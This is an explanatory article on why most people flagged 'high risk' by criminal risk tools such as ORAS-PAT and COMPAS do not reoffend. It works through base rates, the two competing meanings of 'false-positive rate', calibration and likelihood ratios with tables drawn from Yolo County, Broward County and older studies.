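# False positives in criminal risk assessment: what a high risk score means when most flagged people do not reoffend

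## How risk tools decide who is "high risk"

A criminal risk tool is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into a score for the chance of a future act. The predicted act is usually a new arrest or conviction within a set period, but it can be as minor as missing a court date. A person whose score reaches a chosen threshold is labeled "high risk", which researchers often call a flag. Judges, parole boards and hospitals may see the flag or the score when deciding whether to release someone.

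Risk tools are standard in the United States at the bail stage, when a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Over one million American defendants are assessed before trial each year, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026). All 58 of California's trial courts use a tool for this purpose, and they received 172,456 risk reports in the year to June 2024, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* (2025).

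Risk scores also affect sentencing, parole and civil commitment. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to identify convicted people whom judges could divert from prison, and Pennsylvania's parole board has used one in deciding whom to release. In civil commitment, a court confines someone for treatment rather than punishment, sometimes after a prison sentence ends. American courts do this to some sex offenders, and Dutch courts can order long-term treatment in a secure hospital. This is a form of preventive detention, which means confining someone to stop a feared future crime. Jailing a defendant before trial because he seems dangerous is another form.

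The tool doesn't make any of these decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges who receive risk scores and found that the scores have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often depart from the recommendation. In Britain, experts at a 2024 roundtable concluded that little is known about how judges read the risk assessments that probation officers send them, according to notes in the Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026).

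### Statistical and clinical prediction

In clinical judgement, the older way to judge dangerousness, a psychiatrist or psychologist interviews the person, reads the file and forms an opinion without following a fixed rule. Statistical prediction, also called actuarial prediction, replaces that last step with a rule, written in advance, that assigns a set number of points to each fact. In structured professional judgement, which falls between the two, the evaluator works through a set list of factors but makes the final rating personally. *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that professionals in at least 44 countries use structured tools, either actuarial or based on structured professional judgement.

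Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most tools now in use are traditional statistical scales, which are fairly simple. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify was Pennsylvania's parole tool. COMPAS, a commercial product that often comes up in debates about artificial intelligence in court, seems to add up weighted factors in much the same way as the other tools, judging by outside attempts to reconstruct it.

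The case for risk tools began with the poor record of unaided opinion. A 1981 review, which In-Mind cites, found that when clinicians predicted violence by mentally ill offenders released into the community, they were right about one time in three. Later research has generally favoured structured methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparisons between tools and judges as mixed. These comparisons are harder to interpret because a judge's decision reflects more than a prediction. Judges can consider things a tool doesn't record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but tiredness or dislike of someone's manner can also influence them.

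Clinicians and statistical tools both judge a person from experience of similar people. A clinician draws on other patients, training, and the profession's beliefs about people of a certain type. In-Mind describes the case of Thomas, a Dutch man convicted in 1993 of an arson that injured nobody. He was sentenced to four years in prison plus compulsory treatment. Professionals judged him too dangerous to release, and he stayed in confinement until 2008. When he was convicted, many psychologists believed that arsonists as a class were deeply disturbed and very likely to offend again. If that belief shaped the opinions about Thomas, they too were based on a group, and on a mistaken idea of it. With a statistical tool, the group is recorded, so anyone with the data can count how many of its members reoffended.

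### One defendant's score

In this invented example, a 29-year-old man has been arrested for car theft in Yolo County, California, and is being held in the county jail. A probation officer scores him on the seven items of the ORAS-PAT, the pretrial part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which ten California counties use. The officer interviews him for ten to fifteen minutes and checks the answers against official records where possible. The points below follow the score sheet and guide in the University of Cincinnati Corrections Institute's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2014).

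| Item | Points available | This defendant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first arrest | 1 if under 32 | 19 | 1 |
| Warrants for missing court, past 24 months | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | One | 1 |
| Three or more past jail or prison terms | 1 if yes | Two terms | 0 |
| Work at time of arrest | 1 if part-time, 2 if not employed | 20 hours a week | 1 |
| Same home for the past six months | 1 if no | Moved three months ago | 1 |
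| Illegal drug use, past six months | 1 if yes | Yes | 1 |
| Severe drug problem, past six months | 1 if yes | Rates it 4 out of 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0 to 9** | | **6** |

Scores of 0 to 2 count as low risk, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 to 9 as high. His score of 6 therefore makes him high risk by a single point. If he had rated his drug problem at 3 instead of 4, and nothing in his records had contradicted him, he would have scored 5 and been rated moderate. A full-time job would also have lowered his score to 5. If he had claimed to be self-employed and the officer couldn't confirm it in time, the officer would have had to score him as unemployed under the guide, for a total of 7. The car theft adds no points because none of the seven items concerns the current charge.

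The next step is to compare his six points with the outcomes of earlier defendants. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), researchers interviewed 452 defendants in seven Ohio counties between 2006 and 2009, none of whom was in detention, and followed them for an average of twelve months. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. From more than 100 possible predictors, they kept items that correlated with failure and assigned points to each without weighting them by the strength of the correlation. Among people who scored 0 to 2, 5% failed, compared with 18% of those who scored 3 to 5 and 29% of those who scored 6 or more.

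The 29% printed on the score sheet is the share of Ohio defendants in the top band who missed court or had a new arrest on record. The other 71% came to court and had no new arrest on record.

The officer then writes a report for the judge. In Yolo County, the report gives the score for each item, the charges, past convictions, any history of drug use or mental illness, whether the officer has reached a victim, and a recommendation, according to RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT) Validity Study* (2024). The officer may already have overridden the tool's rating on the score sheet, which has space for an override and the reason for it. In-Mind cites several studies in which overrides made predictions less accurate.

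The judge then decides whether the man stays in jail, goes home on a promise to return, or goes home under supervision with conditions such as office visits or a GPS tag. Yolo's judges often go against the probation officers' recommendations. They did so for 104 of the 161 people they released between July 2022 and December 2023 who had a recommendation on file. This is partly because California law forbids probation officers to recommend release for certain violent or serious charges until there has been a public hearing.

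### What "high" means

Six points counts as "high" because somebody chose that number. The Ohio researchers put the boundaries where the failure rate changed along the scale, which is a sensible way to sort people into bands but doesn't settle how much risk should count as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as a value judgement, which seems right. Lowering the threshold catches more people who will commit the predicted act, but it also flags more who never would. Where to set it depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail harmless people compared with freeing dangerous ones.

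Someone also chooses which outcome a tool predicts. The ORAS-PAT counts missing court and being arrested as one outcome, so its flag covers both a defendant who forgets a hearing and one who commits a robbery. New York City's release assessment estimates only the chance that a defendant will return to court. It uses eight factors, and *Updating the Data* (2026), from the city's Criminal Justice Agency, reports that the agency updated the data on past defendants behind it in March 2026. The Public Safety Assessment, which 36 California counties use or are adopting, predicts missed court, any new arrest and violent arrest separately.

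The choice of which outcome to predict matters a great deal because some outcomes are much rarer than others. The base rate is the share of all people assessed who go on to have the predicted outcome. Pollanen gives base rates of 20 to 30% for rearrest of any kind before trial, and 2 to 5% in most places for rearrest on a violent felony charge. A judge who reads "high risk" without being told which outcome it refers to could have the wrong one in mind.

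The remaining choice is how long to follow people. A longer period catches more acts and so raises the base rate. The Ohio researchers followed people for a year on average and thought 18 to 24 months would have been better. RDA Consulting, checking the same tool in Yolo County, used three months because that was the average time defendants there spent on release.

Once these choices are made, "high" may mean only "higher than most". For example, the Public Safety Assessment has a flag for violence. *Smart Justice* (2025), a set of training slides from the Center for Effective Public Policy, which manages the tool, shows that 92% of people with the flag had no new violent arrest, compared with 98% of people without it. Flagged people were therefore unlikely to be arrested for violence, though about four times as likely as the others (8% against 2%).

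### The four possible results

To check a tool, researchers wait until the follow-up period ends and compare each person's label with what the records show. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, describe the simplest version, in which two labels and two outcomes give four possible results. A flagged person is a true positive if the records show the predicted act and a false positive if they don't. A person who was not flagged is a false negative if the records show the act and a true negative if they don't.

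RDA Consulting published enough detail to fill in the table for Yolo County. Its study followed 729 defendants whom judges released between 2020 and 2023. The predicted outcome was any failure within three months, meaning a missed court date, a new offence, or a breach of conditions that led the court to revoke release. The table counts a score of 6 or more as flagged and combines the low and moderate bands as unflagged.

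| | Failure recorded | No failure recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 153 (true positives) | 167 (false positives) | 320 |
| **Not flagged** | 76 (false negatives) | 333 (true negatives) | 409 |
| **Total** | 229 | 500 | 729 |

The base rate of failure was 31.4% (229 of 729 people). Nearly half of the people the tool flagged failed, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Still, slightly more than half of those flagged had no failure on record, even though failure was common and included some fairly minor lapses.

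If the people, scores and threshold stay the same but the predicted outcome changes from any failure to a new offence, the base rate falls to 5.5%, or 40 people. Of the 320 flagged defendants, 22 have a new offence on record and 298 do not, so false positives rise from 167 to 298. The true number of new offences may be somewhat higher. The study's counts for the three kinds of failure add up to exactly 229, which suggests that each person was counted under only one kind, so an arrest after a missed hearing may not show up. The ORAS-PAT's makers built it to predict missed court appearances and new arrests together, so a judge who treats its flag as a forecast of crime alone is using it for something it was not designed to predict.

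A flagged person is counted as a false positive if the records show no predicted act, so some of the 298 may have committed offences that were never discovered. Whether it was a mistake to flag someone who really did not reoffend is a separate and disputed question.

The table also leaves out everyone who stayed in jail. Judges released only about 45% of the Yolo defendants who were otherwise eligible for the study, and nobody can observe what the remaining 893 would have done. Greiner and colleagues explain how this can bias the results. Suppose a judge sees a high score, reads the rest of the file, and detains the flagged people who seem most dangerous. The flagged people who are released are then the safer ones, so fewer of them fail and the tool looks worse than it is. Greiner and colleagues knew of no established statistical method for correcting this, and every earlier check of a pretrial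 tool they knew of had also counted only the people who were released.

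## Two different rates that are both called the false-positive rate

In the Yolo County table, the tool flagged 167 defendants who had no recorded failure. They made up 33% of the 500 defendants with no recorded failure and 52% of the 320 defendants the tool flagged. Researchers and lawyers have called both figures the "false-positive rate."

Statisticians now usually reserve the name "false-positive rate" for the 33%, the share of people flagged among those who don't commit the predicted act. The 52% is the share of flagged people who don't commit the act, or one minus the positive predictive value. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call this second kind of rate a "use error", because someone using a tool has only the forecast to go on. They also note that its name varies more between writers than that of the false-positive rate. Some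 use "false discovery rate", a term borrowed from hypothesis testing.

A tool's sensitivity is the share it flags of the people who go on to commit the predicted act. In Yolo County, the tool flagged 153 of the 229 people who failed, a sensitivity of 67%.

### A thousand defendants

Pollanen gives these figures for the COMPAS violence score. They come from records on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected and described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more is flagged as high. The base rate of violent reoffending was 17.3%, and the flag had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.2%.

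Among 1,000 such defendants, 173 would have a new violent offence on record and 827 would not. The tool would flag about 69 of the 173 (39.6%) and about 76 of the 827 (9.2%).

| | Violent offence recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 69 | 76 | 145 |
| **Not flagged** | 104 | 751 | 855 |
| **Total** | 173 | 827 | 1,000 |

Both rates have the same numerator, the 76 people who were flagged but had no violent offence. Dividing by all 827 people with no violent offence gives the false-positive rate, 9%. Dividing by the 145 flagged people gives the share of flagged people who don't offend, 53% (before rounding to whole people). The second rate is 5.7 times the first because 827 is 5.7 times 145. The two are equal only when a tool flags exactly as many people as there are non-offenders, which a tool that predicts violence will rarely do.

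These figures are uncertain. Pollanen's 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from 41% to 53%, so false positives might be slightly less than half of those flagged. But a flaw in the data suggests their share could be higher than estimated. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people scored too recently for a full two years of follow-up, the two-year files kept those who had reoffended and left out those who had not. In the file covering offences of every kind, 998 of the 3,471 reoffenders should have been excluded, and removing them cuts the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

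The file on violent offences has the same flaw, according to Barenstein, so the 17.3% is probably too high. This doesn't affect the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, but it does affect the positive predictive value. Suppose the violence file has the same proportion of surplus offenders, and the tool flagged them as often as it flagged other offenders. Removing them reduces the number of offenders from 173 to about 123 and the number of flagged offenders from 69 to 49, but leaves the 76 false positives unchanged. The share of flagged people who don't offend then rises from 53% to 61%, while the false-positive rate stays at 9.2%.

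### Swapping the condition

Both rates are conditional probabilities. The false-positive rate is the chance that someone who does not reoffend was flagged, while the other rate is the chance that someone who was flagged does not reoffend. Confusing the two is called the fallacy of the transposed conditional, which lawyers know as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the usual courtroom version, an expert testifies that one innocent person in a thousand would match a bloodstain, and the prosecutor concludes that a defendant who matches has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being innocent.

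A person flagged by the COMPAS violence tool is 47% likely to be dangerous. The fallacy is to conclude that the likelihood is 91% because the tool flags only 9% of harmless people.

Getting from one rate to the other takes two more pieces of information. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the relation, where *p* is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value:

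false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

For COMPAS, the three terms are 0.209, 1.11 and 0.396, and their product is 0.092, or 9.2%. Pulling this figure from the 53% of flagged people who did not offend also requires the base rate and the sensitivity. The two rates tend to be further apart when the predicted act is rarer.

People can mix up the rates for offenders in the same way. The tool flags 40% of the people who later commit violence, and 47% of the people it flags later commit violence. These figures are so close that a reader might not notice which one a report gives.

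The share of all assessed people whom a tool puts in the wrong group differs from both of these rates. In the example it is 18%, made up of the 104 missed offenders and the 76 false positives. A vendor could therefore advertise the flag as 82% accurate, although a rule that flagged nobody would be 83% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 173 offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this kind of accuracy a coarse and often misleading measure.

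### How far apart the rates are in practice

The gap between the two rates is often wide when the predicted act is violence, whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction. In a 1991 hospital study, nurses estimated the chance that newly admitted patients would turn violent within a week, and the researchers counted estimates of 67% or more as high. Mossman (1994) reprints the counts in *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*. ProPublica tested the COMPAS violence score with a lower threshold than Pollanen's, counting medium scores of 5 to 7 as flags too. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) reports on an algorithm that forecasts arrests for violent crime, and the row below uses its figures for white offenders. The last row covers the Yolo County tool's predictions of a new offence.

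| Prediction | False positives | False-positive rate | Share of flagged people without the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: physical attack within a week | 9 | 7% (of 123) | 60% (of 15) |
| COMPAS, medium or high: violent offence | 1,597 | 28% (of 5,718) | 80% (of 1,986) |
| Algorithm in the 2020 paper: violent arrest | 11,246 | 26% (of 42,876) | 85% (of 13,221) |
| ORAS-PAT in Yolo County: new offence | 298 | 43% (of 689) | 93% (of 320) |

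The nurses rarely rated a peaceful patient as high risk, yet 60% of the patients they rated as high risk attacked nobody. That figure is rough because they gave only 15 patients that rating.

Lowering the threshold to count medium scores as flags, as in the COMPAS row, raises the false-positive rate from 9% to 28% and the share of flagged people who don't offend from 53% to 80%. Part of the second increase comes from a lower base rate, since only 11% of the people in ProPublica's table had a new violent offence, compared with 17.3% in Pollanen's data. At Pollanen's base rate, about 72% of the people flagged under the lower threshold would not offend.

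The algorithm's designers deliberately treated missing a violent offender as eight times as bad as flagging a harmless person. The algorithm therefore flags people on fairly weak evidence, which leads to the 85% in the third row.

### Mixed usage in the literature

The term has had two meanings for at least fifty years. Von Hirsch (1972), in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*, argued that false positives are a formidable obstacle to confining people on a forecast. He wrote that the "false positive rate" of existing prediction tables was "disturbingly high" wherever anyone had calculated it. The figures he gives as evidence, in a footnote, are all shares of the people flagged. In a sample of 2,132 men on parole in California, 33% of the worst-scoring third were false positives, as were 26% of those in the worst band. On another set of tables, more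 than half of the young people predicted to violate parole did not.

The same footnote gives enough data to calculate the false-positive rate in the modern sense. The worst-scoring third included 46% of the men who violated parole. That implies that there were about 1,035 violators and 1,100 men who kept to their parole, and that about 235 of the 1,100 were in the worst-scoring third. The false-positive rate was about 21% if that whole third counts as flagged, and about 3% if only the very worst band does.

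The label doesn't affect von Hirsch's argument. He was asking whether the state may confine a person because of a prediction, and the relevant figure for that question is the share of flagged people who would not have done what was predicted. But the label could mislead a reader into comparing his 33% with the 9% for COMPAS and concluding that tools had improved. The comparable COMPAS figure is 53%, although that figure is for predictions of violence, which is much less common than a parole violation.

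Hart, Webster and Menzies (1993), in *Note on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, pointed out that two major reviews had calculated "false positive errors" differently. John Monahan's 1981 book on the clinical prediction of violence counted them as a share of the people predicted to be violent, as Mossman explains, while Randy Otto's 1992 review of later studies counted them as a share of the people who turned out not to be violent. If clinicians' predictions of violence are right about one time in three, their false-positive rate is about 67% by Monahan's method. It could be far lower by Otto's method, but the one-in-three figure alone is not enough to calculate it. A reader comparing the two reviews could easily have concluded that clinicians had become much better at prediction.

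Hart and colleagues wanted authors to say exactly what they meant by false positives, and journals to make them print the four raw counts, from which a reader can work out either rate. Without those counts, even a careful sentence can be impossible to interpret. For example, ProPublica describes a 2006 study of another tool as finding that 42.7% of African Americans "were incorrectly classified as high risk". This could mean 42.7% of all the African Americans assessed, of those who did not reoffend, or of those whom the tool rated high risk.

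Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, accused ProPublica of mixing up the rates. It said the reporters had presented "Model Errors" as if they were "Target Population Errors", its name for errors counted among the people flagged. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this, explaining that the reporters had compared true and false-positive rates, not predictive values. The published tables support the reply. For reoffending of any kind, they list a false-positive rate of 32% and, separately, a positive predictive value of 61%. Still, the summary at the top of the analysis gives both kinds of figure within a few lines, and readers must look closely at the wording to see that the denominators differ.

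### Who needs which rate

A judge knows that the defendant was flagged but not what he will do, so the positive predictive value fits the judge's position. Pollanen considers it the figure judges most naturally care about, and Mossman agrees that it is often what clinicians want to know. Of the defendants with the COMPAS violence flag, 47% had a new violent offence on record, compared with 12% of the others (104 of 855). The flag is therefore informative, even though slightly more than half of the people flagged had no such offence on record.

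A harmless person waiting to be scored knows, or at least believes, that he won't hurt anyone, and wonders whether the tool will flag him. The chance that it will is the false-positive rate, about 9 in 100. That is an average, and Chouldechova found that false-positive rates for COMPAS's general reoffending score were higher among people with longer criminal records. A harmless man with many past arrests therefore has more reason to worry than one with none. Once he is flagged, the 9% doesn't help him, because the judge can't tell that he is harmless. To the judge he is one of 145 flagged people, 69 of whom will later have a violent offence on record.

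Someone comparing tools has a reason to prefer the false-positive rate, together with sensitivity, to the predictive value. Mossman shows why with an invented test that flags half of violent patients and a tenth of the rest. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of them violent, it flags 50 violent and 90 non-violent people, so its positive predictive value is 36%. If a hospital first uses a looser test to pick out 540 of these patients, including 90 of the violent ones, and gives the stricter test only to them, the stricter test flags 45 violent and 45 non-violent people. Its positive predictive value rises to 50% only because a larger share of the people taking it are violent. Mossman concludes that predictive values are a poor measure of a test's own quality. That seems right, though a hospital deciding what to do with a flagged patient still needs the predictive value for its own patients.

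An auditor's conclusion about whether a tool treats two groups alike may depend on which rate the auditor uses. Berk and colleagues imagine a parole tool that flags 60% of the people who will fail and 40% of those who will succeed, among both women and men. Half of the 1,000 women and two-thirds of the 1,500 men fail.

| | Flagged, failed | Flagged, succeeded | False-positive rate | Share of flagged who succeeded |
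|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 300 | 200 | 40% (of 500) | 40% (of 500) |
| **Men** | 600 | 200 | 40% (of 500) | 25% (of 800) |

An auditor who compares false-positive rates will find no difference between the sexes, but one who looks only at flagged people will find that the flag is wrong more often for women. Both findings are correct. The argument over COMPAS and race began with the same kind of disagreement.

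### Calibration

Some tools report a percentage instead of a label or alongside it. Such a tool is calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 10 in 100 people given a 10% chance commit the predicted act. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report how well a tool is calibrated.

The nurses in the hospital study were poorly calibrated. They gave 15 patients at least a 67% chance of violence, and 6 of those patients (40%) attacked someone. They gave another 50 patients a chance between 34% and 66%, and 12 of those (24%) attacked someone. The nurses may have counted more than physical attacks as violence, which would explain part of the gap between their estimates and the attack rates.

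A statistical tool can lose its calibration when it is used in a new place. In Ohio, 29% of people in the ORAS-PAT's top band failed, but in Yolo County 48% did, partly because the study there used a broader definition of failure.

"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning in debates about fairness. Chouldechova calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of their group. A tool could meet that definition and still overstate everyone's risk by the same amount.

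Most of the people a well-calibrated tool flags can still be false positives. Suppose a tool flags 100 people and gives each a 40% chance of committing a violent offence. If it is calibrated, about 40 will commit one and about 60 will be false positives. If only 30 were false positives, that would be evidence against the tool, because its 40% estimate would have been much too low. Whenever a calibrated tool gives every flagged person a chance below 50%, most of the people it flags will be false positives, apart from luck in small samples.

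A tool can also be well calibrated without being able to tell people apart. A tool that gave all 1,000 Broward defendants a 17.3% chance of violence would be perfectly calibrated and of no use to a judge choosing between them. Pollanen notes that the usual methods of recalibration, which adjust a tool's stated chances to match the record, keep people in the same order of risk. If the threshold moves along with the scale, the tool flags the same people and both rates stay the same. If the threshold is a fixed percentage, recalibration may change who is above it, but only as raising or lowering the threshold on the old scale would have. A hospital could correct the nurses' figures by reading "67% or more" as "about 40%", but the same 15 patients would still be at the top of the list, and 9 of them would have attacked nobody.

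## Why most people flagged for a rare crime do not commit it

In Broward County, 47% of the defendants with the COMPAS violence flag had a new violent offence on record. That share depends on how common violence was among everyone assessed. If violence were rarer and the tool distinguished people who would commit it from those who would not just as well, a much smaller share of those it flagged would offend.

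### The likelihood ratio

The calculation is easiest with odds, here the number of people who commit the predicted act divided by the number who don't. Among 1,000 Broward defendants, 173 had a new violent offence and 827 did not, so the odds were 0.209. A tool's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of offenders and 9.2% of non-offenders, so its likelihood ratio was 4.3.

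The number of flagged offenders is the number of offenders times the sensitivity, and the number of flagged non-offenders is the number of non-offenders times the false-positive rate. Dividing the first product by the second gives Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after the flag = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

For Broward County, the odds are 0.209 × 4.3 = 0.90. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.90 / 1.90 = 47%.

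Now suppose the base rate is 3%, which is typical for rearrest on a violent felony charge before trial, and the flag's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same.

| | Violent offence | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 12 | 89 | 101 |
| **Not flagged** | 18 | 881 | 899 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 101 flagged people offend, so the positive predictive value has fallen from 47% to 12%. Non-offenders outnumber offenders by 32 to 1 among everyone assessed, and a likelihood ratio of 4.3 reduces that only to about 7.5 to 1 among those flagged. The flag is still informative, because flagged people are almost six times as likely to offend as the others (12% against 2%).

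### Rosen's suicide index

Psychologists had worked through this problem by the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, imagined a test for suicide risk given to 12,000 psychiatric patients, of whom 40 would kill themselves. Von Hirsch's 1972 article brought the example into the debate over preventive detention and reprinted the counts for three thresholds. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

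| Threshold | Suicides flagged (of 40) | Others flagged (of 11,960) | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged who die by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 2,990 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Stricter | 24 | 1,196 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Very strict | 1 | 60 | 5 | 1.6% |

Rosen assumed these detection rates and thought the 60% at the middle threshold was generous. No threshold gives a hospital a usable list. At the loose threshold, staff would have to guard 3,020 patients to protect 30. The very strict one misses 39 of the 40 suicides and still flags 60 other patients. Rosen considered testing only a high-risk diagnostic group, but doubted that any such group would have a suicide rate much above 2%. Even at 2%, with a likelihood ratio of 6, only about 11% of flagged patients would die by suicide, and many of the suicides would happen outside the group.

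*Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients. Report of a prospective study* (1983) followed 4,800 patients admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital. Many of the measures correlated with later suicide or attempted suicide, but every effort to identify the individual patients failed, much as Rosen's example would suggest.

Rosen meant the argument to cover any infrequent event, and von Hirsch applied it to violent crime. Von Hirsch thought violence was hard to predict because it is rare, has no clear symptoms and depends on the situation. Whether a fight breaks out, and whether it ends in a conviction, depends partly on the victim, the bystanders and the police. A tool that scores only the offender has no information about these people.

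His main evidence was an unpublished 1971 study by Ernst Wenk and James Robison of young offenders in California. Nearly a quarter had a violent offence or known violent behaviour in their past, yet only 2.4% went back into custody for a violent offence within 15 months of release. A psychologist consulted by the researchers estimated that a formula built from the data could find about half of these people, with eight false positives for each one found. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 5, close to the COMPAS figure from Broward County decades later.

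Narrowing the group helped little. The most violent of five subgroups, young people whom staff had referred to a psychiatrist because of their potential for violence, had a violence rate of 6.2%. If the formula worked equally well within that subgroup, about three-quarters of the people it flagged would still be false positives. It would probably do worse, because staff had already used some of the information that separates violent people from the rest when they chose whom to refer. The subgroup also accounted for only 15% of the violence, so detaining people from it alone would protect the public very little.

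Widening the predicted act to include every parole violation raises the base rate to 39.9%, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 5 would then be right about three times in four. Von Hirsch objected that most of these violations are too minor to justify long or indefinite confinement.

### Pollanen's bound

Pollanen turns the odds formula around to ask how strong a flag must be to reach a chosen positive predictive value. Writing *p* for the base rate and *t* for the target value, the answer is:

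likelihood ratio ≥ *t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For a flag that is right half the time, the first fraction is 1, so the required ratio is the number of non-offenders per offender. At a 3% base rate, that is 97 / 3, or about 32.

| Base rate | Ratio needed to be right 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
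| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6 at the thresholds in use. At a 3% base rate, a flag from such a tool is right between 6% and 16% of the time. He uses 50% as a reference point because it means "more likely than not", but he does not argue that the law requires it.

Recalibration does not change the likelihood ratio at corresponding thresholds, because it keeps people in the same order of risk. Some methods give neighbouring scores the same value, which removes some thresholds but never adds a better one. Raising the ratio requires a different threshold or information that better separates people who commit the crime from those who do not.

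### What AUC leaves out

Validation studies usually summarise a tool's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who commits the predicted act has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a tool that assigns scores at random and 1 for a perfect tool.

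The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one offender with one non-offender at a time, however many non-offenders there are for each offender in the real population. Pollanen gives the example of a tool with an AUC of 0.70. Its flag is right about 70% of the time when half the people assessed will offend, about 25% when a tenth will, and about 10% when 3% will. A report that gave only the AUC would not show these differences.

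AUC also summarizes performance across every threshold, including many that no court would use, so it doesn't show how the tool performs at the threshold used to flag defendants. Like the false-positive rate, it is more useful for comparing tools than for helping a judge assess a flagged defendant.

### How firm the limit is

The bound is Bayes' theorem rearranged, and Pollanen acknowledges that epidemiologists have long used the relationship. In psychiatry, *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* credits George Szmukler and others with the point that violence among people with mental disorders is too rare for even a highly accurate instrument to avoid many false positives. The formula does not limit how good a tool can be. One of Pollanen's invented examples, a tool that counts ten yes-or-no risk factors, has a likelihood ratio of 56.7 and would be right about 64% of the people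 it flagged at a 3% base rate.

The claim that courts face a "wall" therefore depends on the estimate that real tools have ratios of 2 to 6, and Pollanen offers little direct evidence for it. He calculates a ratio from individual records only for COMPAS in Broward County, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.8. He infers the ratios of other tools from their AUCs. Desmarais, Johnson and Singh's 2016 review of 19 tools, which he cites, found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and tools with an AUC near 0.70 generally have ratios below 5 at practical thresholds.

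A stricter threshold can raise the ratio. When ProPublica counted medium COMPAS scores as flags, the likelihood ratio was about 1.9, compared with 4.3 for high scores alone. The price is that the flag misses more offenders. To see how steep that price becomes, take a tool with an AUC of 0.70 and suppose that the scores of offenders and non-offenders follow bell curves of equal width. At a 3% base rate, its thresholds would work like this:

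| Offenders flagged | Non-offenders flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 | 13% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 9.3 | 22% |
| 0.002% | 0.00006% | 32 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be correct, such a tool must flag only about one offender in 50,000. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, especially at the extremes, and a ten-point scale has no threshold nearly that strict. Still, a tool of ordinary accuracy will miss nearly all rare violence if its threshold is strict enough for most of its flags to be correct.

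Von Hirsch pointed out that when a parole board releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public hears about it, but when it holds someone who would have been harmless, nobody can tell. Officials therefore have a reason to lower the threshold and flag more people, which usually lowers the likelihood ratio.

Pollanen's projections to other base rates also assume that the ratio of 4.3 measured in Broward County would hold elsewhere, which it might not. The Broward data use a broader definition of violence than a violent felony arrest before trial, and the people who commit the rarer, more serious offences might be easier or harder to tell apart from everyone else. The ratio would probably also be lower in a county that releases its low-risk defendants without assessment, because the tool would be sorting people who are more alike. The 12% figure is best read as an illustration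 of what happens when only the base rate changes.

The recorded base rate also covers only released defendants, so if judges detain the most dangerous people, the true rate is higher and the required ratio is lower. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to his analysis. He replies that even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would reduce the required ratio from 32 to about 16. He also cites Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who compared defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient judges and found that releasing marginal defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point.

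That research is weak support because it concerns marginal defendants, the ones judges disagree about, whereas nearly every judge would detain the most dangerous people. The arithmetic is more persuasive. With a likelihood ratio of 4.3, half of those flagged would commit the crime only if the true base rate were about 19%, six times the recorded 3%.

### Number needed to detain

The number needed to detain is how many flagged people the state must hold to prevent one predicted act. Pollanen adapts it from medicine, where the "number needed to treat" is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit. He calculates it as one divided by the positive predictive value. With a likelihood ratio of 4.3, the number needed to detain is 2.1 at Broward County's base rate, 5.5 at a base rate of 5%, 8.5 at 3% and 12.5 at 2%.

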